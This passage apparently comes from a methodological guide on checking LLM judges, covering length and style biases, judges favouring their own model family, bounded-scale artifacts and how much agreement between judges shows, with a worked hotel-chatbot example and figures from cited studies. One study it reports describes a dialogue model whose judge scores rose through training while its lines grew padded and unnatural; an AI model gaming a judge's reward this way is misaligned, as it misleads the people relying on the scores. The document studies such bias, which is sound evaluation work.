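Richer wording is the clearest case of a feature that influenced the judges but not the listeners. All five judges significantly preferred it, while listeners chose it 54.7% of the time, which was indistinguishable from an even split. Three judges also significantly favoured happy delivery, whereas listeners leaned towards neutral speech. Loudness influenced listeners at least as much as the judges, but Huo and colleagues still treat this effect as an error, because turning up the volume does not improve the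 speech.

The judges' preference for richer wording does not seem to come from duration. Padding the shorter clip with silence or repeating its words did not make it win, and the richer clip still won about 70% of the time against a padded clip of equal length. But the shorter sentences were human simplifications, and some read awkwardly. In the printed example, the original describes the name Perth being used for other settlements, while the simplified version describes just "Perth" being used. A judge could reasonably find the original more natural.

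The judges also differ widely. Richer wording won 57% of the time with SpeechJudge-GRM and 85% with UniSRM, a judge of overall speech quality. If two speech systems differed mainly in how rich their wording was, SpeechJudge-GRM would show a small gap between them and UniSRM a very large one. SpeechJudge-GRM, the naturalness judge, came closest to the listeners on this feature.

*SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected human choices between the two clips in each of 99,000 pairs, and this model was trained on that data. It agreed with people on 77.2% of test pairs, compared with 69.1% for the best general-purpose model. The test used only pairs on which all the human raters agreed, so both figures would probably be lower on ordinary pairs.

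### Editing one feature at a time

A system that writes longer messages usually differs in vocabulary and politeness too, so comparing systems can't show which feature a judge is responding to. To find out, the team changes one feature in existing conversations and has each judge compare the original with the edited version in both orders.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with written answers. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. Counting ties as half, these are the win rates of the longer answer:

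- Llama 3.3 70B: 72%
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 70%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 62%
- GPT-4o: 48%
- Claude Sonnet 4: 44%

With 50 pairs, Claude's 44% could easily have come from an even split by chance. The 28-point difference between Llama and Claude is much harder to attribute to chance.

In another 25 pairs, one answer had been cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was more complete. Each of the five judges chose the longer answer at least 88% of the time. Judges can therefore all detect missing content and still differ in how they treat padding.

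Soumik also compared answers formatted in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) with plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other four judges 73% to 97%. In a simulated chat user's messages, heavy formatting like this would normally be a sign of a machine.

These results make length an unlikely explanation for the MirrorBench split. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the strongest preferences for padding, but it did not favour GPT-4o's imitations over real users. GPT-4o did favour them, although it was neutral about length in Soumik's test. However, the tasks were different, and MirrorBench's prompt told the judges to ignore length.

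Other features need their own edits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) edited answers for length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Informal wording is worth testing when the conversations are casual. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models that graded student work penalised informal language more than any other change of style, despite instructions to ignore style. A judge with the same bias could mark down real users for writing informally.

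Asking a language model to make the edit can change more than the intended feature. Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts versus Rules*, found this with hesitations in simulated phone calls. Prompted models rarely produced repetitions, and GPT-4o-mini put about two thirds of its "um"s and "uh"s on the first word of a turn. A simple program that inserts fillers and repetitions between words at a set rate gave much better control. It skips phone numbers and email addresses and always makes the same insertions in the same text. Wang and colleagues did not test judges, and they warn that control is not the same as realism.

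Suppose guest A thanks the hotel chatbot in most messages and guest B rarely does. The team can delete the thanks from A's messages and have both judges rescore the conversations. If judge 1's gap falls from 0.30 to 0.12 while judge 2's stays at 0.10, the thanks explain most of the difference between the judges. If neither gap moves, the team can try another feature. The team should also make a neutral edit of about the same size, such as changing the dates of the stay, to check that editing alone doesn't change the scores.

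Reading the judges' explanations is no substitute for this. Huo and colleagues found that explanations mentioned length in at most 3% of cases after the change of wording, even though that change strongly affected the verdicts. In the UniSRM explanations they checked, words such as "loud" and "volume" never appeared after a change of loudness.

Telling a judge to ignore a feature doesn't reliably work. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence its verdict lowered its preference for richer wording only from 70.1% to 69.5%. That preference didn't depend on duration, so the instruction may have been about the wrong feature.

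### Matching or adjusting for length

When editing is impractical, the team can compare only conversations of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this when comparing two medical models under two judges. On all questions, one model's win rate was 58.8% with the first judge and 52.8% with the second. On questions where the two answers were within 20% of each other in length, the rates were 56.9% and 48.1%. The difference between the judges grew from 6.0 to 8.8 points, so length does not seem to explain it.

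Matching can discard most of the data. In some of the paper's other comparisons, only 6 to 50 of 516 questions had answers of similar length. The conversations that remain may also be unusual for both systems, such as the shortest from one and the longest from the other.

Regression keeps all the conversations. Kishore regresses the difference between LLM and human scores on length, to see whether the LLM rewards length more than people do. The same method works for two judges without any human ratings:

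judge 1's gap − judge 2's gap = a + b × (length of A − length of B)

The team calculates the gaps and lengths for each scenario and fits a and b across all of them. The difference between the judges that would remain if A and B wrote equally long messages is a, and b is how much more judge 1 rewards each extra word. If the judges' gaps differ by 0.20 on average, A's messages are 10 words longer on average and b is 0.015, then length accounts for 0.15 of the difference and the remaining 0.05 is a.

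This can explain why the judges differ, but not which of them treats length correctly. The effect it attributes to length may also come from a correlated feature, such as politeness. If A's messages are longer in every scenario, a is an extrapolation to a case outside the data.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) used a third approach with human raters. The better outputs in its data were nearly always longer, and people preferred them 70.3% of the time. The team then regenerated the outputs so that the better ones were shorter, and the figure fell to 43.7%. If length adds the same amount in one case as it takes away in the other, the two effects separate like this:

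advantage at equal length = (20.3 − 6.3) / 2 = 7.0 points

effect of length = (20.3 + 6.3) / 2 = 13.3 points

The 20.3 and −6.3 are the two win rates minus 50%. The paper warns that the 13.3 points are not all bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting can change quality in other ways. People may also consider length, so an effect of length on an LLM judge is not necessarily an error.

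### Rating named components

The team can ask each judge to rate several named components as well as overall naturalness, rather than guess which feature matters. For the hotel guests, these might be fluency, everyday wording, suitable length, and whether each message responds to the one before. A separate call for each rating is safer, because ratings given in the same call may influence one another.

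The team then compares the judges' gaps on each component. If the gaps agree on the components but not overall, as with X and Y, the judges weight the components differently. If the gaps disagree on a component, the team reads examples for that component. One judge may rate the wording of "hi need a room fri" as ordinary, while the other rates it as careless.

To estimate the weights, the team can regress each judge's overall ratings on its component ratings. This works only if the components explain the overall rating reasonably well. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites explained variance ranging from 10% for one judge to 74% for another. At 10%, the team can learn very little from the fitted weights about how the judge reached its overall rating, and the list of components is probably missing an important one.

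Judges can also use the same component names differently. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) had two judges rate summaries on coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. The judges separated the four qualities about as sharply as experts did, but different pairs of qualities rose and fell together. Two judges may therefore both report a "fluency" score without measuring quite the same thing.

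Another risk is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every component score. Sunkavalli found that on two sets of essays, no LLM judge showed a stronger halo than the worse of two human raters. But the estimates depended heavily on the calibration. Halo estimates for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another, so halo figures from different studies can't be compared.

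Listing the components in the prompt does not determine how much weight a judge gives each one. Cao and colleagues gave four judges the six attributes that best predicted a set of reference choices. All four then agreed with those choices more often, but one judge's fitted weights moved further from the target weights. Collecting the component ratings and combining them in code with weights chosen in advance is more reliable. If the team can't justify one set of weights, it can report the component gaps and the weighting at which the leader changes. For X and Y, the team would report that X leads only if fluency counts for more than 62.5% of naturalness.

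### When brevity is part of naturalness

Adjusting for length makes sense if length is unrelated to the quality being measured, but in casual conversation the two are often related. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) explains that each situation has its own typical features of language, called a register, and that text seems unnatural when it departs from them. For example, if a guest in a booking chat writes a full paragraph to ask for a late checkout, the length is part of what makes the chat unnatural.

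*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) shows what can happen when a judge rewards completeness instead. A small model was trained to predict the next line of everyday conversations, with an LLM judge scoring how close each line was in meaning to the real one and how much of its information it included. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model's lines became long and full of needless affirmations and side details. When two annotators chose the more natural and appropriate line, the trained model won none of its comparisons with real people's lines, while the untrained model won 36.5% and a model trained directly on the real lines won 47.25%.

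Now suppose that real hotel guests write an average of 8 words per message, while guest A writes 9 and guest B writes 25. Adjusting for length would remove one of A's main advantages. The adjusted gap shows which guest would sound more natural if both wrote equally long messages, but the team will use the guests as they are. MirrorBench's instruction to ignore the length of the user's messages has a similar effect, because a judge that follows it can't penalise an imitator for writing too much.

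Shorter is not always more natural either. In Samanta and colleagues' study, people liked the model with the shortest messages least. A better standard is the length of real messages in the same setting. If the team has some, it can report how far each guest's typical message length is from that of real guests, alongside the unadjusted and adjusted gaps. The main claim should be based on the unadjusted gap if the definition of naturalness includes how much people write, and on the adjusted gap if it covers only wording. The team should make that choice in the plan, because the two gaps can have opposite signs.

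## Testing whether a judge favours its own model family

A Claude judge that gives Claude's conversations the highest scores may be right. Family preference is favour that a judge shows to texts from its own model family or provider beyond what their quality merits, so a test needs an independent measure of that quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks whose answers can be checked, and found that some of the judges' preference for their own outputs was justified because those outputs were better. Naturalness has no correct answers to check against, so researchers have to compare the judge with other judges or with people.

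*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows how misleading the raw scores can be. Ten models judged their own and one another's selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap in favour of its own selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) report that correcting one confound in such tests could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

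### Comparing the gaps of two judges

Suppose guest A runs on a model from provider P and guest B on a model from provider Q. The hotel team has one judge from each provider score the same conversations, with these invented results:

| | Guest A (provider P) | Guest B (provider Q) | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from P | 4.3 | 3.9 | +0.4 |
| Judge from Q | 3.8 | 3.7 | +0.1 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is one gap minus the other:

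0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

This is the difference between two judges' gaps, so the paired test described earlier applies. Severity cancels as before, and so does the real difference between the guests.

The estimate does not show which judge is partial. The real gap is 0.25 if each judge favours its own provider's guest by 0.15, 0.1 if only the judge from P is partial, and 0.4 if only the judge from Q is. If a judge from a third provider also gives a gap of 0.1, the judge from P is the more likely source of the difference.

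The estimate doesn't show that family is the reason either, because the judge from P may favour long messages and guest A may happen to write them. To separate these two explanations, the team needs several systems from each provider. If the judge from P favours guest A but none of P's other systems, the cause is probably something specific to guest A.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applied this method to peer review, using papers that had both a human review and an LLM-assisted one. Scores in the LLM-assisted reviews were higher than in the human reviews by 0.340 points for LLM-assisted papers and by 0.244 points for papers written by people. Most of the 0.340-point difference was therefore general leniency rather than favouritism, and only 0.096 points were specific to LLM-assisted papers (one-tailed p = 0.058).

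Noise from rerunning the judge can also be larger than the effect. Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland checked data extracted by five AI models and told the judge which model had done the work. They detected a same-family difference in scores, but after they adjusted for the judge's strictness, the difference was smaller than the judge's own variation between runs for three of the five models and borderline for the other two.

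### Four families judging one another

In a fully crossed design, every judge rates the same texts from every family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this design with four families of open-weight models. Four judges each compared the families' answers to 194 prompts, in all six pairings and both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). The judges chose the better answer, not the more natural one. No judge rated its own outputs, so the study measured preference for a family rather than for the judge's own text.

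The table gives win rates, counting half a win for each side when the verdict changed with the order. The last column shows how much more a judge favours its own family than it favours the other three, which is the comparison a researcher might try first.

| Family | Win rate with its own judge | Average with the other three judges | Same-family lift (points) | Own judge's support for its family minus its support for others (points) |
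|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The measure in the last column had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the families' answers. It makes Qwen, whose answers were the strongest overall, appear strongly biased, and Yi, whose answers were the weakest, appear unbiased. Comparing judges on the same family's answers removes the effect of strength. All four families then get a significant lift from their own judge, and Qwen's is no larger than Yi's.

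To check whether a real difference in quality explained the lift, Awuni and colleagues used 248 comparisons on which two human annotators agreed and all four judges had given verdicts. When they added the human verdicts to their statistical model, the same-family coefficient rose only from 0.370 to 0.382. The annotators agreed on only 66.5% of the comparisons they rated, so smaller differences in quality could have gone unnoticed.

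### Outside judges and human votes

Commercial judges have given less consistent results. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested how well 24 models behave under pressure, for example whether they stay honest when a lie would be easier. They used Claude Opus 4.5 as the main judge and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore about 450 transcripts on a 1–5 scale. Claude Opus 4.5 rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than the other models, compared with 0.39 for GPT-5.2 and 0.35 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the difference-in-differences estimate is slightly negative.

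Petrova and Burden conclude that there was no meaningful bias, but they give no margin of error. If the transcripts were spread evenly over the models, only about 56 came from Claude. The published standard deviations and correlation then imply a standard error of roughly 0.14 for the comparison with GPT-5.2. The results would also be consistent with a real preference of 0.2 points.

*EUDAIMONIA* also used a Claude judge, and its ranking of 26 models hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro judged instead (Spearman's rho of at least 0.96). This supports the ranking as a whole but is weak evidence about any one family's position in it. Two neighbouring models from the same family could both move up six places, and rho would still be 0.97.

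Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared judges with people instead. Five judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The table shows how much higher or lower each provider's win rate was with the judge than with the voters, in percentage points:

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Own provider minus average of the others |
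|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 | +12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −13.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 | +19.3 |

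By the last column, three judges favoured their own provider and Haiku disfavoured it. Luna's figure is not clearly different from zero, but Luna strongly favoured Anthropic. (It ran with reasoning turned off, which may have affected its verdicts.)

The last column probably overstates family preference. Every judge rated Mistral's and Alibaba's systems lower than the voters did, which raises the figure for all five judges. Sonnet gets +12.9 even though it favoured Google's systems more than Anthropic's.

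Comparing different judges on the same provider's systems, as Awuni and colleagues did, gives a different result. The two outside judges favoured Anthropic by an average of 6.8 points, so Opus was only 3.4 points above that average and Sonnet 0.5. The average tells us little, though, because the two outside judges are 35 points apart. For Google's systems, Flash-Lite's +15.5 is only slightly higher than Haiku's +12.6. The judges clearly have different preferences, but these are only loosely related to the judge's own provider.

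Han and Kim also describe an analysis that the Arena team published in September 2026. Twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from that year, including some in which a judge had written one of the answers. Most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. If the judges came from several providers, family preference can't explain this disagreement, because most of them would have been unrelated to the model they chose. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each comparison had just one vote.

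*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also found that, after controlling for quality, its ten judges showed no significant self-preference on average, but the effect varied substantially between them. A team therefore can't correct its own judge's gap by subtracting an average from the literature.

### Why a judge might favour related text

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text from a related model. Awuni and colleagues measured this on the first 400 characters of each answer. The judges assigned tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

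Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the preference. Something else could make a text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge, and predictable text may sometimes be better. They suggest an experiment that varies predictability while keeping quality fixed.

If judges do reward predictability, they could also favour imitations by models of any family over real users, because real people's messages may be less predictable to a language model than another model's imitation of them. This could partly explain why GPT-4o and GPT-5 preferred GPT-4o's imitations to real users on MirrorBench.

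A judge may also favour a model because the two make similar mistakes, or because the judge recognises its own writing. The Decoder reports on experiments in which judges tended to favour models whose errors were similar to their own, as measured by CAPA. The forum post *manipulating self preference in llms* cites research in which judges that were better at recognising their own writing also preferred it more strongly.

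A judge may favour a system from another company if that system was trained on text that the judge's model generated. Before calling a judge unrelated to a system, the team should try to find out which models generated the system's synthetic training data.

A judge's training can also change its scores without producing much favouritism. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained language models to have different characters and had them judge the same stories. The judge's character shifted its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Sharing a model family did not help a judge recognise the author's character. Two judges from one provider may therefore differ considerably, as Haiku and Opus do in Han and Kim's data, if the provider trained them to behave differently.

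### False bias on bounded scales

The difference-in-differences estimate assumes that a judge's severity moves every score by the same amount, which isn't true on a bounded scale. In the earlier example of two unbiased judges, system B's lead was 19.7 points with the strict judge and 4.4 with the lenient one.

Suppose the strict judge comes from B's family. The estimated family preference is then 19.7 − 4.4 = 15.3 points, even though the true preference is zero. If the lenient judge comes from B's family instead, the estimate is −15.3 points, and that judge appears to be biased against its own family. These false estimates can arise whenever the judges differ in severity and the systems differ in quality.

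Bounded scales can also hide a real preference. Suppose a judge overestimates the naturalness of each of B's conversations by 0.3 standard deviations. This raises B's pass rate from 59.9% to 70.9% with the strict judge, but only from 97.7% to 98.9% with the lenient one. This effect may be present in Petrova and Burden's results. The two newest Claude models averaged about 4.65 out of 5 in the full benchmark, and the Claude judge was more lenient than GPT-5.2, so it had less room to show a preference.

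CoMPASS shows how a difference in the way judges use the scoring scale can look like a difference in how they treat a model family. The Claude models' scores fell under pressure with the GPT-5.2 judge but not with the Claude judge. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the GPT judge's tendency to avoid 0s, which affected the Claude models most because they had the lowest scores in the control conversations.

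The ordinal model from earlier can correct for this if the team adds a term for family:

probability of score k or higher = Φ(naturalness of the system + family preference − judge's threshold for k)

The family term applies only when the judge and the system are related. In the example with two unbiased judges, it is zero because the underlying gap is the same for both. Standardising each judge's scores would remove only part of the false bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, also use a statistical model to separate self-bias from quality. They criticise earlier studies for assuming that LLMs and people distribute their ratings the same way.

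Pairwise comparison avoids the thresholds, but an inconsistent judge pulls win rates towards 50%. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the Gemma judge changed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs when the order was reversed, and each of those pairs counted as a tie. Gemma gave its own answers a win rate of 54.3%, 8.4 points higher than the 45.9% they received from the other judges. Ties alone could raise the win rate from 45.9% to nearly 50%, which would account for about half of the difference. They could not raise it to 54.3%, so at least some of the preference seems to be real.

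### Excluding related judges or modelling the preference

The simplest solution when comparing two systems is to exclude judges from either system's provider, as the hotel team's plan does. The team can lose its most capable judges this way, and the remaining judges may still be biased. For example, a team comparing a Claude model with a Gemini model could have chosen GPT-6 Luna as the outside judge, but Luna favoured Anthropic's systems more than any Anthropic judge did.

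Excluding comparisons that involve a judge's own provider is harder in a benchmark that covers every major provider. In Han and Kim's data, doing so would have removed 31% to 63% of the sample, depending on the judge.

If each judge in a pointwise study skips its own provider's systems, differences in judge severity no longer cancel out. Suppose three equally natural systems come from three providers, each with its own judge. Two judges give every system they score 4.0, and the third gives 3.4. The system from the strict judge's provider is scored only by the two lenient judges and averages 4.0, while the other two systems average 3.7, so the exclusion alone creates a gap of 0.3.

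A team can instead have every judge score every system and estimate the family preference in the statistical model. This keeps all the data, but the team needs several families and several judges, and has to pay for the extra ratings. The model should let the preference differ between judges, since a single value would fit neither Opus nor Haiku, though separate estimates are less precise. With only two systems and one judge from each system's family, no statistical model can distinguish the preference from a real difference in naturalness.

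A compromise is to use one judge from each family and average their gaps. In the two-by-two example, the average is 0.25, which is correct if both judges favour their own families equally. If only the judge from P favours its own family, the real gap is 0.1, so the average is 0.15 too high. An unbalanced panel can be less accurate. When Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four judges with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes changed.

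Whichever option the team chooses, it can report the gap with and without the related judges. If guest A leads by 0.25 with all the judges and by 0.23 with only the unrelated ones, family preference makes little difference to the claim. If the lead falls to 0.05, the team should base its claim on the unrelated judges and report the larger figure as well.

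## What agreement or disagreement between judges shows

Suppose two judges from unrelated providers both rate guest A as more natural than guest B. Repeating a comparison on the same texts with another judge is called cross-judge replication. It doesn't draw a new sample of conversations, so if guest A's batch happens to be unusually convincing, both gaps will be too large.

Adding judges therefore removes only part of the uncertainty. With the pilot's figures and 151 scenarios, one judge's gap has a standard error of about 0.071. If the judges' gaps correlate at 0.5 across scenarios, averaging two judges lowers the standard error to 0.062, and averaging more can't lower it below 0.050. Doubling the number of scenarios to 302 lowers it to 0.050 with a single judge.

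Scoring new conversations with the same judge tests whether the gap arose by chance in the first sample, but not whether it depends on that judge's preferences. To check both, the team can have both judges score a second batch. If only the second judge scored it and the gap vanished, the team couldn't tell whether the new judge or the new conversations were responsible.

### Replication tested against human votes

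Researchers need human judgments of the same comparisons to find out whether a replicated conclusion is more likely to be right. Han and Kim had human votes for 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, which covered nine systems in 33 pairings. The votes record general preference rather than naturalness. Each LLM judge saw every comparison with the responses in both orders, and Han and Kim counted a change of verdict as a tie.

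The votes showed a statistically significant winner in 23 of the 33 pairings. Coverage is the share of those 23 on which a judge, or two judges in agreement, also found a significant winner. Precision is how often that winner matched the voters' winner. Kappa compares single verdicts with single votes, and tau compares the rankings of the nine systems.

| Source of the conclusion | Kappa | Tau | Coverage | Precision |
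|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 of 23 | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 of 23 | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 of 23 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 21 of 23 | 20 of 21 (95%) |
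| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | | | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Haiku and Luna agree | | | 8 of 23 | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | | | 8 of 23 | 7 of 8 (88%) |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that judges would often disagree with single votes but would still rank the systems much as voters did. They were right about the single votes, where the median kappa was 0.22. But the rankings agreed less than they predicted, with a median tau of 0.67, below their threshold of 0.8. A tau of 0.89 means that a judge put 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order to the voters. A tau of 0.67 means 6 reversed pairs, and 0.17 means 15, not far from the 18 that a random order would give on average.

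The replication test used the three cheaper judges, one from each provider. Their precision averaged 0.80 when each was used alone and 0.90 when two had to agree. All of the improvement came from pairs that included Luna. Half of Luna's 14 conclusions were wrong, and requiring Haiku to agree removed six of the seven wrong ones while keeping all seven right ones. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite did not improve precision, because each had made only one mistake and it was the same one.

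A team that had started with Haiku would have done worse by adding Luna. It would have lost 15 correct conclusions and kept its one wrong conclusion, leaving it with a conclusion on only 35% of the comparisons. Without human votes, the team could not have known which judge was unreliable.

Collecting more verdicts from a poorly aligned judge did not help much. Opus failed to reliably reproduce the voters' direction on 8 of the 23 pairings and Luna on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts each. Haiku and Flash-Lite reproduced it reliably on 22 pairings with 25 verdicts, while the human votes needed at least 50 on eight of them.

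The size of the improvement in precision depends heavily on which judges were in the study. Its 95% interval, from 0.05 to 0.19, comes from resampling the comparisons with the same three judges, so it does not account for how the result would vary with a different three. After seeing the results of the three Claude judges, Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge, for what they describe as logistical reasons.

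### When every judge opposes the voter

Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner in 2,351 of the comparisons. All three disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of these, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with the voters were independent.

Judges can all disagree with a vote without sharing a bias. Each comparison had only one vote, and voters sometimes pick an answer that most people would reject. Every competent judge would disagree with such a vote.

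Noise of this kind could account for the whole difference. Suppose 25% of votes go to the answer that most people would reject, and each judge picks that answer 15% of the time, independently of the others. Then:

one judge disagrees with the vote: 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 32.5%

all three disagree, as predicted from independence: 0.325³ = 3.4%

all three actually disagree: 0.25 × 0.85³ + 0.75 × 0.15³ = 15.6%

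These are almost exactly the published figures, even though the judges in the example share no bias. The real judges may still share one, since other combinations of voter noise and bias would fit equally well. Han and Kim report one result that points towards noise. Over whole pairings, where the errors of single voters largely average out, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23.

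### How much a second finding adds

The value of a second judge depends on how often it repeats the first judge's mistakes. Suppose that, before any judging, the team thinks there is a 50% chance that people would find a gap between guests A and B. A judge detects a real gap 80% of the time and reports a false one 20% of the time. The false-gap rate is well above 5% because it includes the judge's systematic preferences as well as chance. (In Baumann and colleagues' text-labelling tasks, GPT-4o's rate was 26%.) If one judge finds a gap, the probability that it is real is:

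(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

If a second judge with the same error rates also finds it, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, the probability is:

(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.94

Now suppose the second judge tends to react to the same features as the first. It repeats a true finding 90% of the time and a false one 70% of the time:

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.84

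The second judge raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.84 instead of 0.94. If it repeated false findings as often as true ones, the probability would stay at 0.80.

A failed replication gives the team more information here. If the second judge does not find the gap, the probability that it is real falls from 0.80 to 0.57, because that judge fails to reproduce 10% of true findings and 30% of false ones. This fits Han and Kim's view that replication is better for screening out unreliable judges than for replacing human validation.

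Repetition rates as high as 0.9 and 0.7 are realistic, at least for single verdicts from related judges. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) recorded spoken conversations between pairs of AI models and asked whether each model kept to its assigned role. Five human experts and two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, assessed 140 performances. Opus matched the experts' majority verdict on 125, Sonnet matched it on 119, and the two LLM judges matched each other on 128.

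These figures imply that both judges disagreed with the experts on 12 performances, compared with about two if their errors were independent. Sonnet gave the same verdict as Opus on 116 of the 125 performances where Opus matched the experts (93%) and on 12 of the 15 where Opus did not (80%). With those rates, the probability in the example would be 0.82.

A single noisy vote can't explain this overlap as easily, because the reference is the majority of five votes. But the experts listened to the recordings while the judges read text, which could explain some of the cases where both judges disagreed with the experts. Two judges from different providers might also overlap less.

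### Juries and mixed panels

Some researchers combine several verdicts into a majority vote, often called a jury or panel. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. The improvement shrinks as their errors overlap. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

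Here k is the number of votes and r is the average correlation between their errors.

The simplest jury is one judge asked several times. Yang and colleagues tried this on LLMBar, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary. The errors in a judge's repeated answers had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Five votes from one judge are therefore equivalent to about 1.0 independent votes with Qwen3 and 1.3 with MiniMax.

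On these deliberately misleading comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. With only 419 items, that rise could be chance. If the five votes had been independent and each right 46.3% of the time, the majority would have been right only 43% of the time, because majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the voters have, including a mistaken one.

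A panel of models from different families should do better if the families make different mistakes. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets, according to the summary in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026).

Kohli then measured how independent the judges in a mixed panel are. Nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. They judged 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets, and the reference answer for each pair was the majority answer of 100 human annotators. This task is very different from judging naturalness, but with so many annotators per pair, noise in the reference is a much smaller problem than in Chatbot Arena.

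On the main dataset, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard statistical model of annotator errors, closed at most 11% of this shortfall. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were wrong on 29 of them.

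The best single judge roughly matched the panel on that dataset (71.8%) and beat it on the other two (84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%). Kohli concludes that adding judges can't substitute for independent evaluation. That is fair, but a team without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on the main dataset, so a judge picked at random would on average have done 4.5 points worse than the panel.

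The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges had a tau of 0.78, below the two best judges (0.89) but above the average of the five (0.66). Vaugrante and Hagendorff similarly found that averaging three models brought ratings closer to human ones. A mixed panel protects against an unlucky choice of judge, but agreement within it is much weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of judges.

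In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They expected the different designs to make different mistakes. On four sets of dialogues and replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.57 to 0.65 between the judges but 0.35 to 0.53 between the judges and the human labels. Across all nine datasets, the LLM judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, when about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent.

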